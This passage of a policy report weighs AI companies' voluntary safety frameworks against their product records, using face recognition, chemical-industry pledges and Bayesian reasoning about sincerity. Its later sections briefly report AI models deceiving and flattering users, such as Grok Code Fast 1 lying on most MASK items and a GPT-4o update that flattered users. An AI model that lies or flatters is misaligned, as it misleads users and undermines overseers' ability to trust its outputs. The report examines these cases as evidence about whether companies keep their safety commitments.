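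Other rules are weaker. Microsoft tells customers to "avoid" using the software for ongoing surveillance, and it relies on them to get consent from the people they scan. It can also struggle to see what customers do. Its terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians when, in September 2025, it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, but it did so only after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

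### Microsoft's two sets of rules

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as OpenAI's newer document, covers far fewer systems than the Standard but makes firmer promises about them.

| | Responsible AI Standard (2022) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All Microsoft AI systems | Microsoft's most advanced models |
| Who sets the limits | Each product team, for its own product | Microsoft, in published thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy |
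| What happens if a system misses them | The team works on the gap, plans how to manage it or changes the intended uses | Microsoft reduces the risk to medium or lower, or pauses development and deployment |
| Who approves release | Named reviewers, with the Office of Responsible AI involved in sensitive uses | Executive officers or their delegates |

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its frontier framework in February 2026, but neither has thresholds yet because the company is still working out how to test for them. Models that Microsoft rates low or medium risk go back to the company-wide program, which therefore has to deal with most of the harms people encounter.

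Microsoft rewrote the Standard in the year to mid-2026, and it now includes requirements for frontier models. A team following the Standard should face the same expectations as one following the frontier framework. None of the other products examined so far has such a direct link to its maker's frontier rules. Meta's company-wide risk review, for example, is separate from its frontier framework.

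But Microsoft has skipped a safety review of a frontier model before. In late 2022, after the second version of the Standard took effect, it ran small tests in India of Bing with an early version of GPT-4. A safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI had not yet reviewed the tests. When the *New York Times* asked in 2024, Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed it. The board was separate from the Standard, and the tests caused no known harm, but they show that a company with detailed rules may still skip a review when it is in a hurry.

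### Amazon's pause on police use of Rekognition

On June 10, 2020, a day before Microsoft's promise, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition's face recognition. Amazon did have police customers, including a sheriff's office in Oregon, so in that respect it gave up more than Microsoft. It hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice.

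Amazon's pause covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024 *FedScoop* reported that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition, whose stated purpose was to find images and videos containing nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information. Amazon denied relaxing the pause and pointed out that Rekognition has many features unrelated to matching faces. The listing doesn't show that the FBI was using Rekognition to recognize faces.

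Amazon also kept selling the face analysis features that Microsoft had withdrawn. In June 2024 *Wired* reported that Network Rail, the public body that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, had used Rekognition on images of station passengers to estimate their age, gender and emotions. Amazon still offered these features in 2025, with a warning that they can't determine what a person feels. The scientific objection that Microsoft accepted applied equally to Amazon's software.

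Amazon's frontier framework, published in February 2025, is more precise than its pause on police sales of Rekognition. The framework sets thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards. Amazon has never published an error rate or other condition that would end the pause, so it could resume police sales without breaking a stated rule. It also hasn't published an internal rulebook comparable to Microsoft's Standard, though it does publish usage rules for customers.

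### Face recognition on Ring doorbells

In December 2025 Amazon added face recognition to its Ring doorbells and cameras. If the owner turns on a feature called Familiar Faces and labels a visitor, Ring can send an alert with that person's name. To recognize labeled visitors, the software also has to analyze the faces of other people who come to the door.

A Virginia resident sued Amazon in June 2026 in a proposed class action alleging that Ring collected the faces of millions of people without their knowledge. Amazon had earlier said that it encrypts face data, doesn't share it, and deletes unidentified faces after 30 days, according to Ferra.ru's *На Amazon подали в суд за распознавание лиц в дверных звонках Ring* (2026). In September Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they were using general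 state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized (Kimery, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, 2026).

Google faces two similar suits over its Nest cameras. Both companies have switched off the features in Illinois, which has the strictest consent law, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). This suggests the law there has protected people more than either company's voluntary rules have.

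Microsoft also leaves it to customers to obtain consent, but it vets them and limits how they may use face recognition. A doorbell owner is subject to no comparable check and can't realistically ask every courier for permission. Amazon's own drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, so many could have their faces scanned repeatedly while working.

### Are company-wide rules better evidence?

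The strongest promises in frontier frameworks concern models that may not exist yet, but company-wide rules can be tested against decisions that affect current customers. Microsoft withdrew features that customers were using, and it turned down a police department before public pressure peaked in 2020. Those decisions are better evidence of consistent standards than the wording of its company-wide rules or its frontier framework. The evidence is still modest, because face recognition is a tiny part of Microsoft's business and withholding a leading frontier model would cost far more.

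The Standard's wording is vaguer on the most important point, since a product team can set its own limit, miss it and still comply by writing a plan for managing the gap. A good company-wide system would combine the Standard's breadth with the frontier framework's published thresholds and promise to pause. Amazon's record shows what can happen without published rules that apply across products. It paused police use of one face recognition service and five years later introduced another for use at people's front doors.

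### The scores

| Question | Microsoft's face recognition | Amazon Rekognition | Ring's Familiar Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, compelled |
| Thresholds | Partly, voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Partly, voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
| Condition for withholding | Yes, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, compelled |
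| Responsibility and resources | Yes, voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public reporting | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary |
| Outsiders | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, compelled |
| Total out of 7 | 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Without compelled measures | 5 of 7 | 2 to 5 of 7 | 0.5 to 3.5 of 4 |

Microsoft gets "partly" for thresholds because its teams must set them but can release a product that misses some. Its safeguards depend mainly on the type of customer and use, not on a measured level of risk. It gets "partly" for reporting because its review figures cover the whole company and don't separate out face recognition. NIST has tested its software, but outsiders have little way to check whether its customers follow the rules.

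Amazon has published some test results for Rekognition, and researchers can pay to test the service themselves, but Amazon did not take part in NIST's 2019 study. Amazon's recommended score of 99 percent doesn't count as a threshold because it is advice to customers and doesn't require Amazon to do anything.

Two of Ring's three compelled ratings come from a 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which had accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. The settlement requires a privacy program with outside assessments. The third rating reflects the Illinois law.

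Microsoft's 5 points all come from voluntary measures and equal ChatGPT's score. But much of Microsoft's score comes from written policy, and Microsoft has disclosed more of its policy than Amazon has. Amazon's score ranges are wide enough that its internal rules may be just as good.

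## What voluntary pledges in other industries have predicted

Microsoft and Amazon are only two companies, so we can't use their face recognition rules to estimate how often a company that is careful in one area is careful in another. Studies of other industries have much larger samples. US chemical companies made a joint safety pledge in 1989, and economists have since compared thousands of plants owned by signers and non-signers. Accounting researchers have examined whether companies that break one kind of law tend to break others.

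### How conduct in one area could affect another

A company with a shared safety culture has similar habits in all its divisions, because the same managers set budgets, decide promotions and respond to bad news.

Decoupling means adopting a policy for show without changing practice. The company gains the trust of regulators and customers, who can't easily see that nothing has changed.

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad. An executive who is proud of the company's work to prevent bioweapons attacks might worry less about harm from its content feed.

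| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | What a neglected feed suggests about frontier promises |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety culture | Standards rise and fall together across products | The company probably neglects them too |
| Decoupling | Written policy improves but practice doesn't | They may be for show |
| Moral licensing | Good conduct in one area comes before worse conduct in another | The company may be keeping them |

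A strict frontier policy alongside a neglected feed is consistent with both decoupling and moral licensing, but the company actually follows the frontier policy only under moral licensing. Conduct in one area may also have no effect on conduct in the other, with managers responding to the profits and penalties in each.

### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but like the Seoul commitments, they let each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" without saying how much, so a company could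 arguably comply by using less office paper.

Chief executives signed a self-assessment every year, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published the first large test of the program, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the program. Before the program began, members and non-members were improving at about the same rate. After it began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members'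 rose by only about 2.

The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. They were more confident that the program hadn't helped its members. They also suggested the program may have helped indirectly, by drawing attention to the companies that stayed out.

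Members and non-members are hard to compare because companies choose whether to join. If companies with hard-to-clean plants are the most likely to sign up, the program will look less effective than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this by finding plants whose owners had joined for reasons unrelated to the plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the program too, although nothing about that plant had changed.

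A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in a voluntary program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. That increase equals nearly four years of reductions, since plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year. The size of the effect is uncertain because most of the analyses in an earlier draft of the study showed no clear change. But neither the earlier draft nor the later version found that the pledge reduced pollution on average.

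A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution. King and Lenox had suggested that this happens because membership makes careless companies look like careful ones, so regulators and campaigners put less pressure on them and they make less effort. This is worse than ordinary decoupling, because the pledge also weakens outside pressure that was working before.

### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which studied 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after allowing for the kinds of companies that join, the economists estimated that the program had cut the rate at members' plants by 69 percent, from 4.31 to 1.32.

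That estimate is shaky. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The estimate also implies that without the program, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants did.

If the result is right, it may be because companies gain more from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. Accidents lead to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers have their own reasons to follow safety rules. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company that paid for it might get little back. Members may have kept the part of the pledge that served their own interests.

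### Outside checks

Members were not very open about their work in the program's early years. In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 plants run by members and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

The industry told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member also had to get certification from an independent auditor, as many critics had wanted. Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 did not find a benefit from this reform. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on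 emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

These studies could have missed a small improvement. But one likely reason for the results is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have good procedures and still pollute as much as before. An audit of an AI company could have the same weakness if the auditors checked only whether staff had followed the safety framework.

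### Pledges that seem to have worked

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who found that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited competition among them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

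Independent certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues cite two studies that found certified plants improved their environmental performance. Companies choose whether to seek this certification, so it may attract those that already intend to improve, whereas the chemical association required every member to be certified. Some studies of the US government's 33/50 program, a voluntary scheme for cutting toxic chemicals, found that it reduced participants' pollution, while others found no effect.

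In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later described three features that effective programs share. They face a credible outside threat from campaigners or the government, they have an impartial way to judge compliance, often through third parties, and they give members a forum for changing the rules. The later results from the chemical industry suggest that impartial checks do little by themselves. The nuclear institute had both inspections and a regulator that could close a plant.

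### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, promising to serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) used a database of fines for breaking federal law to compare 141 of these companies with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to match the signatories on measures such as size, profitability and growth.

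Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have a violation in a given year. About 54 percent of the weighted sample had one, which implies rates of roughly 65 percent for signatories and 44 percent for their peers. The difference was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signatories did not improve relative to their peers between 2018 and 2020, or between the two years before the statement and the two years after it.

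The database includes only violations that regulators caught, and prominent companies may attract more inspections. Two years is also a short time to change a large company. Still, if the statement had marked a real change of policy, some sign should have appeared. Almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards to approve the statement, which suggests they didn't expect it to change much.

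Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They argue that signing should reveal something about the signer, because a dishonest executive runs a greater risk of contradicting the statement and being publicly shamed for it. They found that signatories had better commercial ratings for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment, and that their ratings for workers and communities improved further in later years. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

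Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher ratings among signatories, but argue that such ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses and don't track its violations or emissions. If so, decoupling would raise ratings, because it improves what companies say about themselves without changing what they do. The withdrawals from Russia are better evidence for the pledge, because leaving a market can be expensive, but the difference between signatories and other companies was small.

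Microsoft's withdrawal of face analysis features that customers were using is similar evidence, because it also required a sacrifice. The scorecard of the White House commitments can't show whether signing changed anything, because it covered only companies that had signed.

### From one kind of misconduct to another

The accounting researcher Aneesh Raghunandan, who co-wrote the Business Roundtable study, has also examined whether misconduct spreads within a company. In early results summarized in *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), he found that companies that deceived their investors were more likely to be breaking other laws in the same year, for example by underpaying workers or skipping required maintenance.

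Raghunandan concluded that incentives explained this pattern better than a bad culture did. A culture usually lasts for years, so if it were the cause, the two kinds of misconduct should also be linked across different years. For violations with a quick payoff, he found a link only within the same year. For example, a company about to miss a profit target might inflate its accounts and put off maintenance at the same time, then stop doing both once the pressure had passed.

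He then studied underpayment more closely, because the Labor Department records when each violation began and ended. In Raghunandan (2021), in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*, he followed listed companies from 2004 to 2015 and found no overall link between underpaying workers and deceiving investors. The relationship depended on whether the company had been caught:

- While a company was underpaying workers undetected, it was 1.8 percentage points less likely to commit financial misconduct, perhaps because it was already saving enough money.
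- Once the department caught it, the likelihood rose by 2.1 points.

Raghunandan interprets this as companies switching from one kind of misconduct to the other. But the two figures nearly cancel out, so a company that had been caught was about as likely to deceive its investors as one that had never underpaid anyone. The first figure is also significant only at the 10 percent level.

Culture did matter in one respect, since companies with a worse history of obeying the law were more likely to underpay workers. Personal liability also mattered. After two US appeals courts made it harder to hold executives personally responsible, companies in those regions became about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to underpay workers. After three other courts made it easier, companies in their regions became about 2 points less likely to do so.

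These results only weakly support the idea that a company careless with one product will be careless with all of them. They suggest asking whether two products are under the same pressure. A rush to launch before a competitor could weaken tests of both a chatbot's persona and its knowledge of biology, but a feed's advertising revenue gives a company no direct reason to weaken a bioweapons test.

### Executives' private conduct

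Individuals may be more consistent than companies. *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a record of legal infractions outside work were more likely to commit fraud. In a 2011 version of the study, fraud was about 120 percent more likely at companies whose chief executive had such a record, according to Accounting Today's *Executives' Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*.

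That is a large relative difference, but fraud is rare. If 2 percent of companies with a law-abiding chief executive committed fraud, 4.4 percent of the others would, and more than 95 percent of those others would not. Davidson and his colleagues also studied executives who owned expensive cars, boats and houses. These executives were no more likely to commit fraud, but their companies had looser controls.

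This research supports looking at who made a decision as well as which company made it, as with the choices Elon Musk made personally at Tesla. But it links private lawbreaking to fraud, which is quite different from linking an executive's decisions about one product to their decisions about another.

### Evidence for moral licensing

Ormiston and Wong tested moral licensing in *License to Ill* (2013), a study of 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had behaved more responsibly toward society tended to behave more irresponsibly afterwards. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a point of appearing moral in public.

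The study is observational and its sample is small. Managers who expected trouble might have done good works in advance to soften the criticism, which would produce the same pattern even if none of them felt this entitled them to misbehave.

This explanation requires the good deed to come first, so timing gives a rough way to check it at AI companies. Meta's staff found in 2019 that its software was recommending teenagers' accounts to predatory adults, years before Meta published a frontier framework. Pride in its frontier safety work therefore can't explain how Meta handled those early warnings. That pride could still have influenced later decisions, but nothing in the public record shows that it did.

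### How far these findings apply to AI companies

As written, the Seoul commitments resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program before 2005, when it did not yet require outside checks of members' work. The industry's record gives little reason to expect that signing such a pledge makes a company safer.

Some conditions are better for AI pledges. Only 20 companies have signed, so journalists and researchers can follow each one, and a careless company can't hide as easily as it could among 160 chemical firms. California can now enforce parts of the frameworks, which gives the promises some of the legal backing that the nuclear institute had. But AI companies compete intensely, while regulation protected nuclear operators from much of the competition that could have tempted them to cut corners.

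The small number of companies also makes a statistical test nearly impossible. Suppose eight AI companies signed a pledge and eight didn't, and each group had the same violation rate as its counterpart in the Business Roundtable study. About five signers and three or four non-signers would have a violation, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

AI companies also change their promises faster than researchers can test them. The chemical studies had a decade or more of emissions figures, and the program they examined kept the same basic design for most of that time. An AI company can remove an inconvenient promise before having to act on it, so counting broken promises would make that company look reliable.

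Severe harms are the hardest to study. King and Lenox measured emissions partly because accidents at chemical plants were too rare for them to learn much about any one company. The later accident study found 304 accidents in nearly 24,000 plant-years of data. At that rate, eight companies with one plant each would have about one serious accident in ten years. Most of the catastrophes that frontier frameworks describe have never happened, so researchers have to study smaller steps, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and published the results before release.

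The contrast between accidents and pollution may still be useful. If companies mainly keep the promises that protect themselves, an AI company has a strong reason to guard its model weights, because a thief could take its most valuable asset. It has less reason to prevent its model from helping someone make a weapon, since the victims would probably be strangers and investigators might never trace the attack to the model.

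## How much a gap says about sincerity

The studies of chemical plants and fined companies describe groups. To judge a single company, such as Meta or xAI, we have to decide how much a carelessly run product should lower our trust in its frontier safety commitments. That depends partly on what "sincere" means, but mostly on how often companies that would keep such commitments run their products just as carelessly.

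### Three meanings of sincerity

A promise can be sincere in the sense that the people who made it meant it. The executives who agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024 may have intended to hold back a dangerous model. Outsiders can't see what they intended, and those executives can change their minds or leave.

Sincerity can also mean willingness to keep a promise when it is costly. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text, the promise to withhold a dangerous model, only matters once a company has a model that would earn money but that it can't make safe enough. At that point, how much revenue the company will give up matters more than what it believed two years earlier.

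Compliance depends on luck, law and competence as well as sincerity, though people sometimes call a company "sincere" to predict that it will comply. A company that would never give up revenue to keep a commitment could comply for years because none of its models reached a threshold. Faulty tests could also lead a company to release a dangerous model even if it was willing to lose a lot of money to avoid doing so.

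The sense of sincerity we can test by looking at products is a company's willingness to accept losses for safety, because companies regularly have to choose between safety and clicks or sales. This willingness comes in degrees, since a company might accept a month's delay but not a year's. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section calls a company insincere if it would release a profitable model that it had promised to withhold.

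Some companies' promises limit what they are prepared to do. In the first version of its framework, Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable." Google warned in 2025 that it might follow its framework only if other developers adopted similar protocols. Under wording like this, a company that refuses to take ruinous losses hasn't necessarily broken its promise, but it also never offered to take them.

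### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when two friends agree where to meet. It is much less informative when the speaker benefits from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A careless AI company wants the public's trust as much as a careful one does, so both will promise to be careful.

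A costly signal is an action that a pretender would not find worth copying. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. The degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful. The action has to be harder for a pretender to justify, so a company that publicly burned $10 million would show only that it had the money. Delaying a lucrative model for safety is a better signal, because a company that cares only about revenue would gain little from the delay except a better reputation.

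Signing the Seoul commitments was weak evidence of sincerity, because companies face large burdens only when a model crosses a threshold. California now fines companies for violating their own frameworks, but the fines are small relative to the largest companies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

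Signing may still have been evidence of how a company behaved. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on those commitments, found that high-scoring companies tended to be early signatories. But they may have signed early because they already had safety staff, in which case the promise reflected what they were already doing and didn't change it.

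CSET points out that an organization's signals can reinforce or contradict each other. A company that has a strict frontier framework but neglects its feed sends contradictory signals. CSET also notes that openness can conflict with privacy and security, so a company may have a good reason to keep some of its safety work secret.

### Innocent and damaging explanations

A gap between a company's frontier promises and its products has several possible causes, and each would have other effects that we could look for.

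| Explanation of the gap | What else we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Innocent: the framework never covered the product | The company follows the framework strictly on the models it does cover |
| Innocent: other laws already cover the product | The company obeys those laws readily, and acts on its own when it finds a harm they miss |
| Innocent: experts dispute the harm | The company pays for better research, publishes it and acts on the results |
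| Innocent: different managers run the product | Problems stay in one division, and top executives did not make the key decisions |
| Damaging: a safeguard would reduce revenue | The company adopts safeguards that cost nothing and rejects those that reduce use |
| Damaging: the frontier promise has cost nothing yet | The company weakens or reinterprets the promise as its models approach a threshold |

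Scope explains the gap for most of the products examined here. But it doesn't explain why a company set no limits elsewhere for its feed, so one of the other explanations must also apply.

A company that relies on regulators in good faith can look the same as one that does only the legal minimum. The two differ when staff discover a harm before any regulator does, as Meta's staff did when they measured late-night use among teenagers in 2022. A company acting in good faith would then have to decide for itself how to respond.

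Meta argues that the harm is disputed, and in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) it points to other pressures on teenagers, such as schoolwork and substance abuse. The science is uncertain. But a company that honestly doubted whether its product was harmful would try to find out, and Meta dropped Project Mercury, its research into that question. This makes honest doubt a less convincing explanation for Meta's conduct, though it doesn't rule it out.

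We can test whether a gap exists because different managers handle product safeguards and frontier safety by finding out who made the decisions. Former xAI employees have criticized weakened safeguards on Grok that Elon Musk reportedly encouraged, according to the OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026). If Musk did encourage this, the explanation fails for xAI, because he would probably also decide whether to withhold a dangerous model.

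Both damaging explanations can be true of the same company. Evidence for the first comes from the product, such as Facebook weakening a safety change until visits stopped falling, while evidence for the second has to come from the framework and how the company applies it.

### The probability calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these considerations:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

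The prior odds are the odds that a company is insincere before we see the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the company is insincere than if it is sincere. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after we see the evidence. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50 percent.

Suppose 90 percent of insincere companies and 80 percent of sincere ones have an out-of-scope gap, meaning a lower standard on a product that the framework never covered. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. If a company is initially considered equally likely to be sincere or insincere, finding such a gap raises the probability that it is insincere from 50 percent to 1.125/2.125, or about 53 percent.

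Now suppose that 40 percent of insincere companies and 10 percent of sincere ones have committed an in-scope breach, meaning they failed to do something their own framework promised. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the chance of insincerity to 80 percent.

| Observation | Insincere companies | Sincere companies | Likelihood ratio | Chance of insincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
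| Out-of-scope gap | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| No out-of-scope gap | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| In-scope breach | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| No in-scope breach | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

All of these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But an out-of-scope gap is weak evidence of insincerity largely regardless of the exact figures, because most companies seem to have one. Only Waymo's cars, among the products scored, earned a clear yes for thresholds, and Waymo never signed the Seoul commitments. If 85 percent of companies have a gap and half of all companies are sincere, the gap is most informative when every insincere company has one and 70 percent of sincere companies do. Even then, finding a gap raises the chance of insincerity only from 50 to 59 percent.

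For the same reason, the absence of a gap is more informative than its presence. With the figures in the table, the probability of insincerity falls from 50 percent to 33 if a company applies equally good standards to its products, but rises only three points if there is a gap. Critics may therefore learn more by looking for companies that took care when they didn't have to than by collecting examples of neglect.

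The conclusion also depends on how likely someone thought insincerity was beforehand, so two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the company. Someone who starts with a 20 percent estimate that a company is insincere should move to 22 percent after seeing an out-of-scope gap, or to 50 percent after seeing an in-scope breach.

Several gaps are stronger evidence of insincerity than one only if they are independent. Suppose a company has three gaps, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the chance of insincerity starts at 50 percent. If the gaps are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the chance rises to 77 percent. If all three have a single cause, so that anyone who knew about the first could have predicted the others, the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the chance rises only to 60 percent.

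Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Meta's late-night notifications, its cosmetic surgery filters and its suggestions of teenagers' accounts to strangers involved different teams, but the wish to increase use may have motivated all three. Twenty examples of the same motive wouldn't make the argument 20 times stronger than one example would.

### Which gaps count for more

A gap is stronger evidence of insincerity if few sincere companies would have one like it. Suppose 30 percent of insincere companies, but only 10 percent of sincere ones, would ignore a harm that they knew about and could have fixed cheaply. Ignoring such a harm would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 50 percent chance that a company is insincere to 75 percent.

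A company that knew about a problem cannot plead ignorance. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a mistake that a careful company could make once, since OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch. xAI has less of an excuse for Grok's images, because safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers about them.

The cost of the remedy matters because sincerity here means how much a company will pay for safety. If a company refuses a safeguard that would cost 0.1 percent of its revenue, we should doubt that it would withhold a model worth 10 percent. We learn much less if it refuses a safeguard that costs 10 percent, since it might still have paid 5 percent.

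A decision by the person who would also decide whether to release a frontier model is better evidence about a company's sincerity than a decision by a distant product manager. Mark Zuckerberg's alleged rejection of a ban on cosmetic surgery filters is therefore stronger evidence than a mistake in the software that recommends accounts.

Concealing a product's harms counts heavily against a company's sincerity. A company that hides a harm probably knows that other people would object to it. Outsiders also learn about frontier safety mostly from the companies' own reports, so if a company hides unwelcome results about a social media feed, we have reason to doubt its reports about bioweapons tests. A company's conduct on a product rarely bears this directly on the evidence for its frontier commitments.

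Public claims to the contrary have a similar effect. If courts confirm the states' allegations that xAI and OpenAI misled the public about Grok and ChatGPT, the deception will be stronger evidence of insincerity than the original faults, which a company could have left in place through slowness or poor judgment.

### Restraint that costs revenue

By the same rule, voluntary restraint counts in a company's favor. Suppose 30 percent of sincere companies and 10 percent of insincere ones have given up significant revenue for safety without being forced to. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the chance of insincerity falls from 50 percent to 25 percent. If the same company has committed an in-scope breach with a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined ratio is about 1.33 and the chance of insincerity is 57 percent, so the breach slightly outweighs the restraint.

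Microsoft showed this kind of restraint on a narrower product when it withdrew face analysis features. Meta's two-hour limit for teenagers does not count, because Meta agreed to it in a settlement.

The most developed argument about restraint concerns Anthropic. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of the company's actions that seemed inconsistent with its safety mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list. He cited measures he described as "very costly to us commercially," including strict biological safeguards, supporting California's SB 53, delaying the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both lists.

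Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these decisions and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If a company would have had to delay a model anyway, a sincere company is no more likely to delay it than an insincere one, so the delay's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Anthropic markets itself partly as the careful AI company, so some restraint may benefit the company overall by attracting customers and staff. The best evidence of sincerity would be a sacrifice that the company never advertised or could not expect to recoup.

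### Breaches within the frameworks

Breaches of a commitment within its stated scope are better evidence about a company's sincerity than gaps outside it, because the company chose the promise, the wording and usually the test. Gallagher describes several possible breaches, but the article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for such violations, so its examples don't show how often companies comply.

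The clearest case is xAI, which in August 2025 published its own 50 percent limit on how often its models could lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on MASK, the relevant test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that can act by itself.

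OpenAI's case is less certain. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework seemed to require that models with this rating have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

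Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project also argued that an older, weaker model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release.

A disputed breach is weaker evidence of insincerity than a clear one, because a sincere company can write an unclear rule. If 50 percent of insincere companies and 25 percent of sincere ones would end up in a dispute like this, the chance of insincerity rises to 67 percent, compared with 80 percent for a clear breach.

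Google's possible breaches mostly involve late reporting. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a first, short safety report only about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google denied this. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

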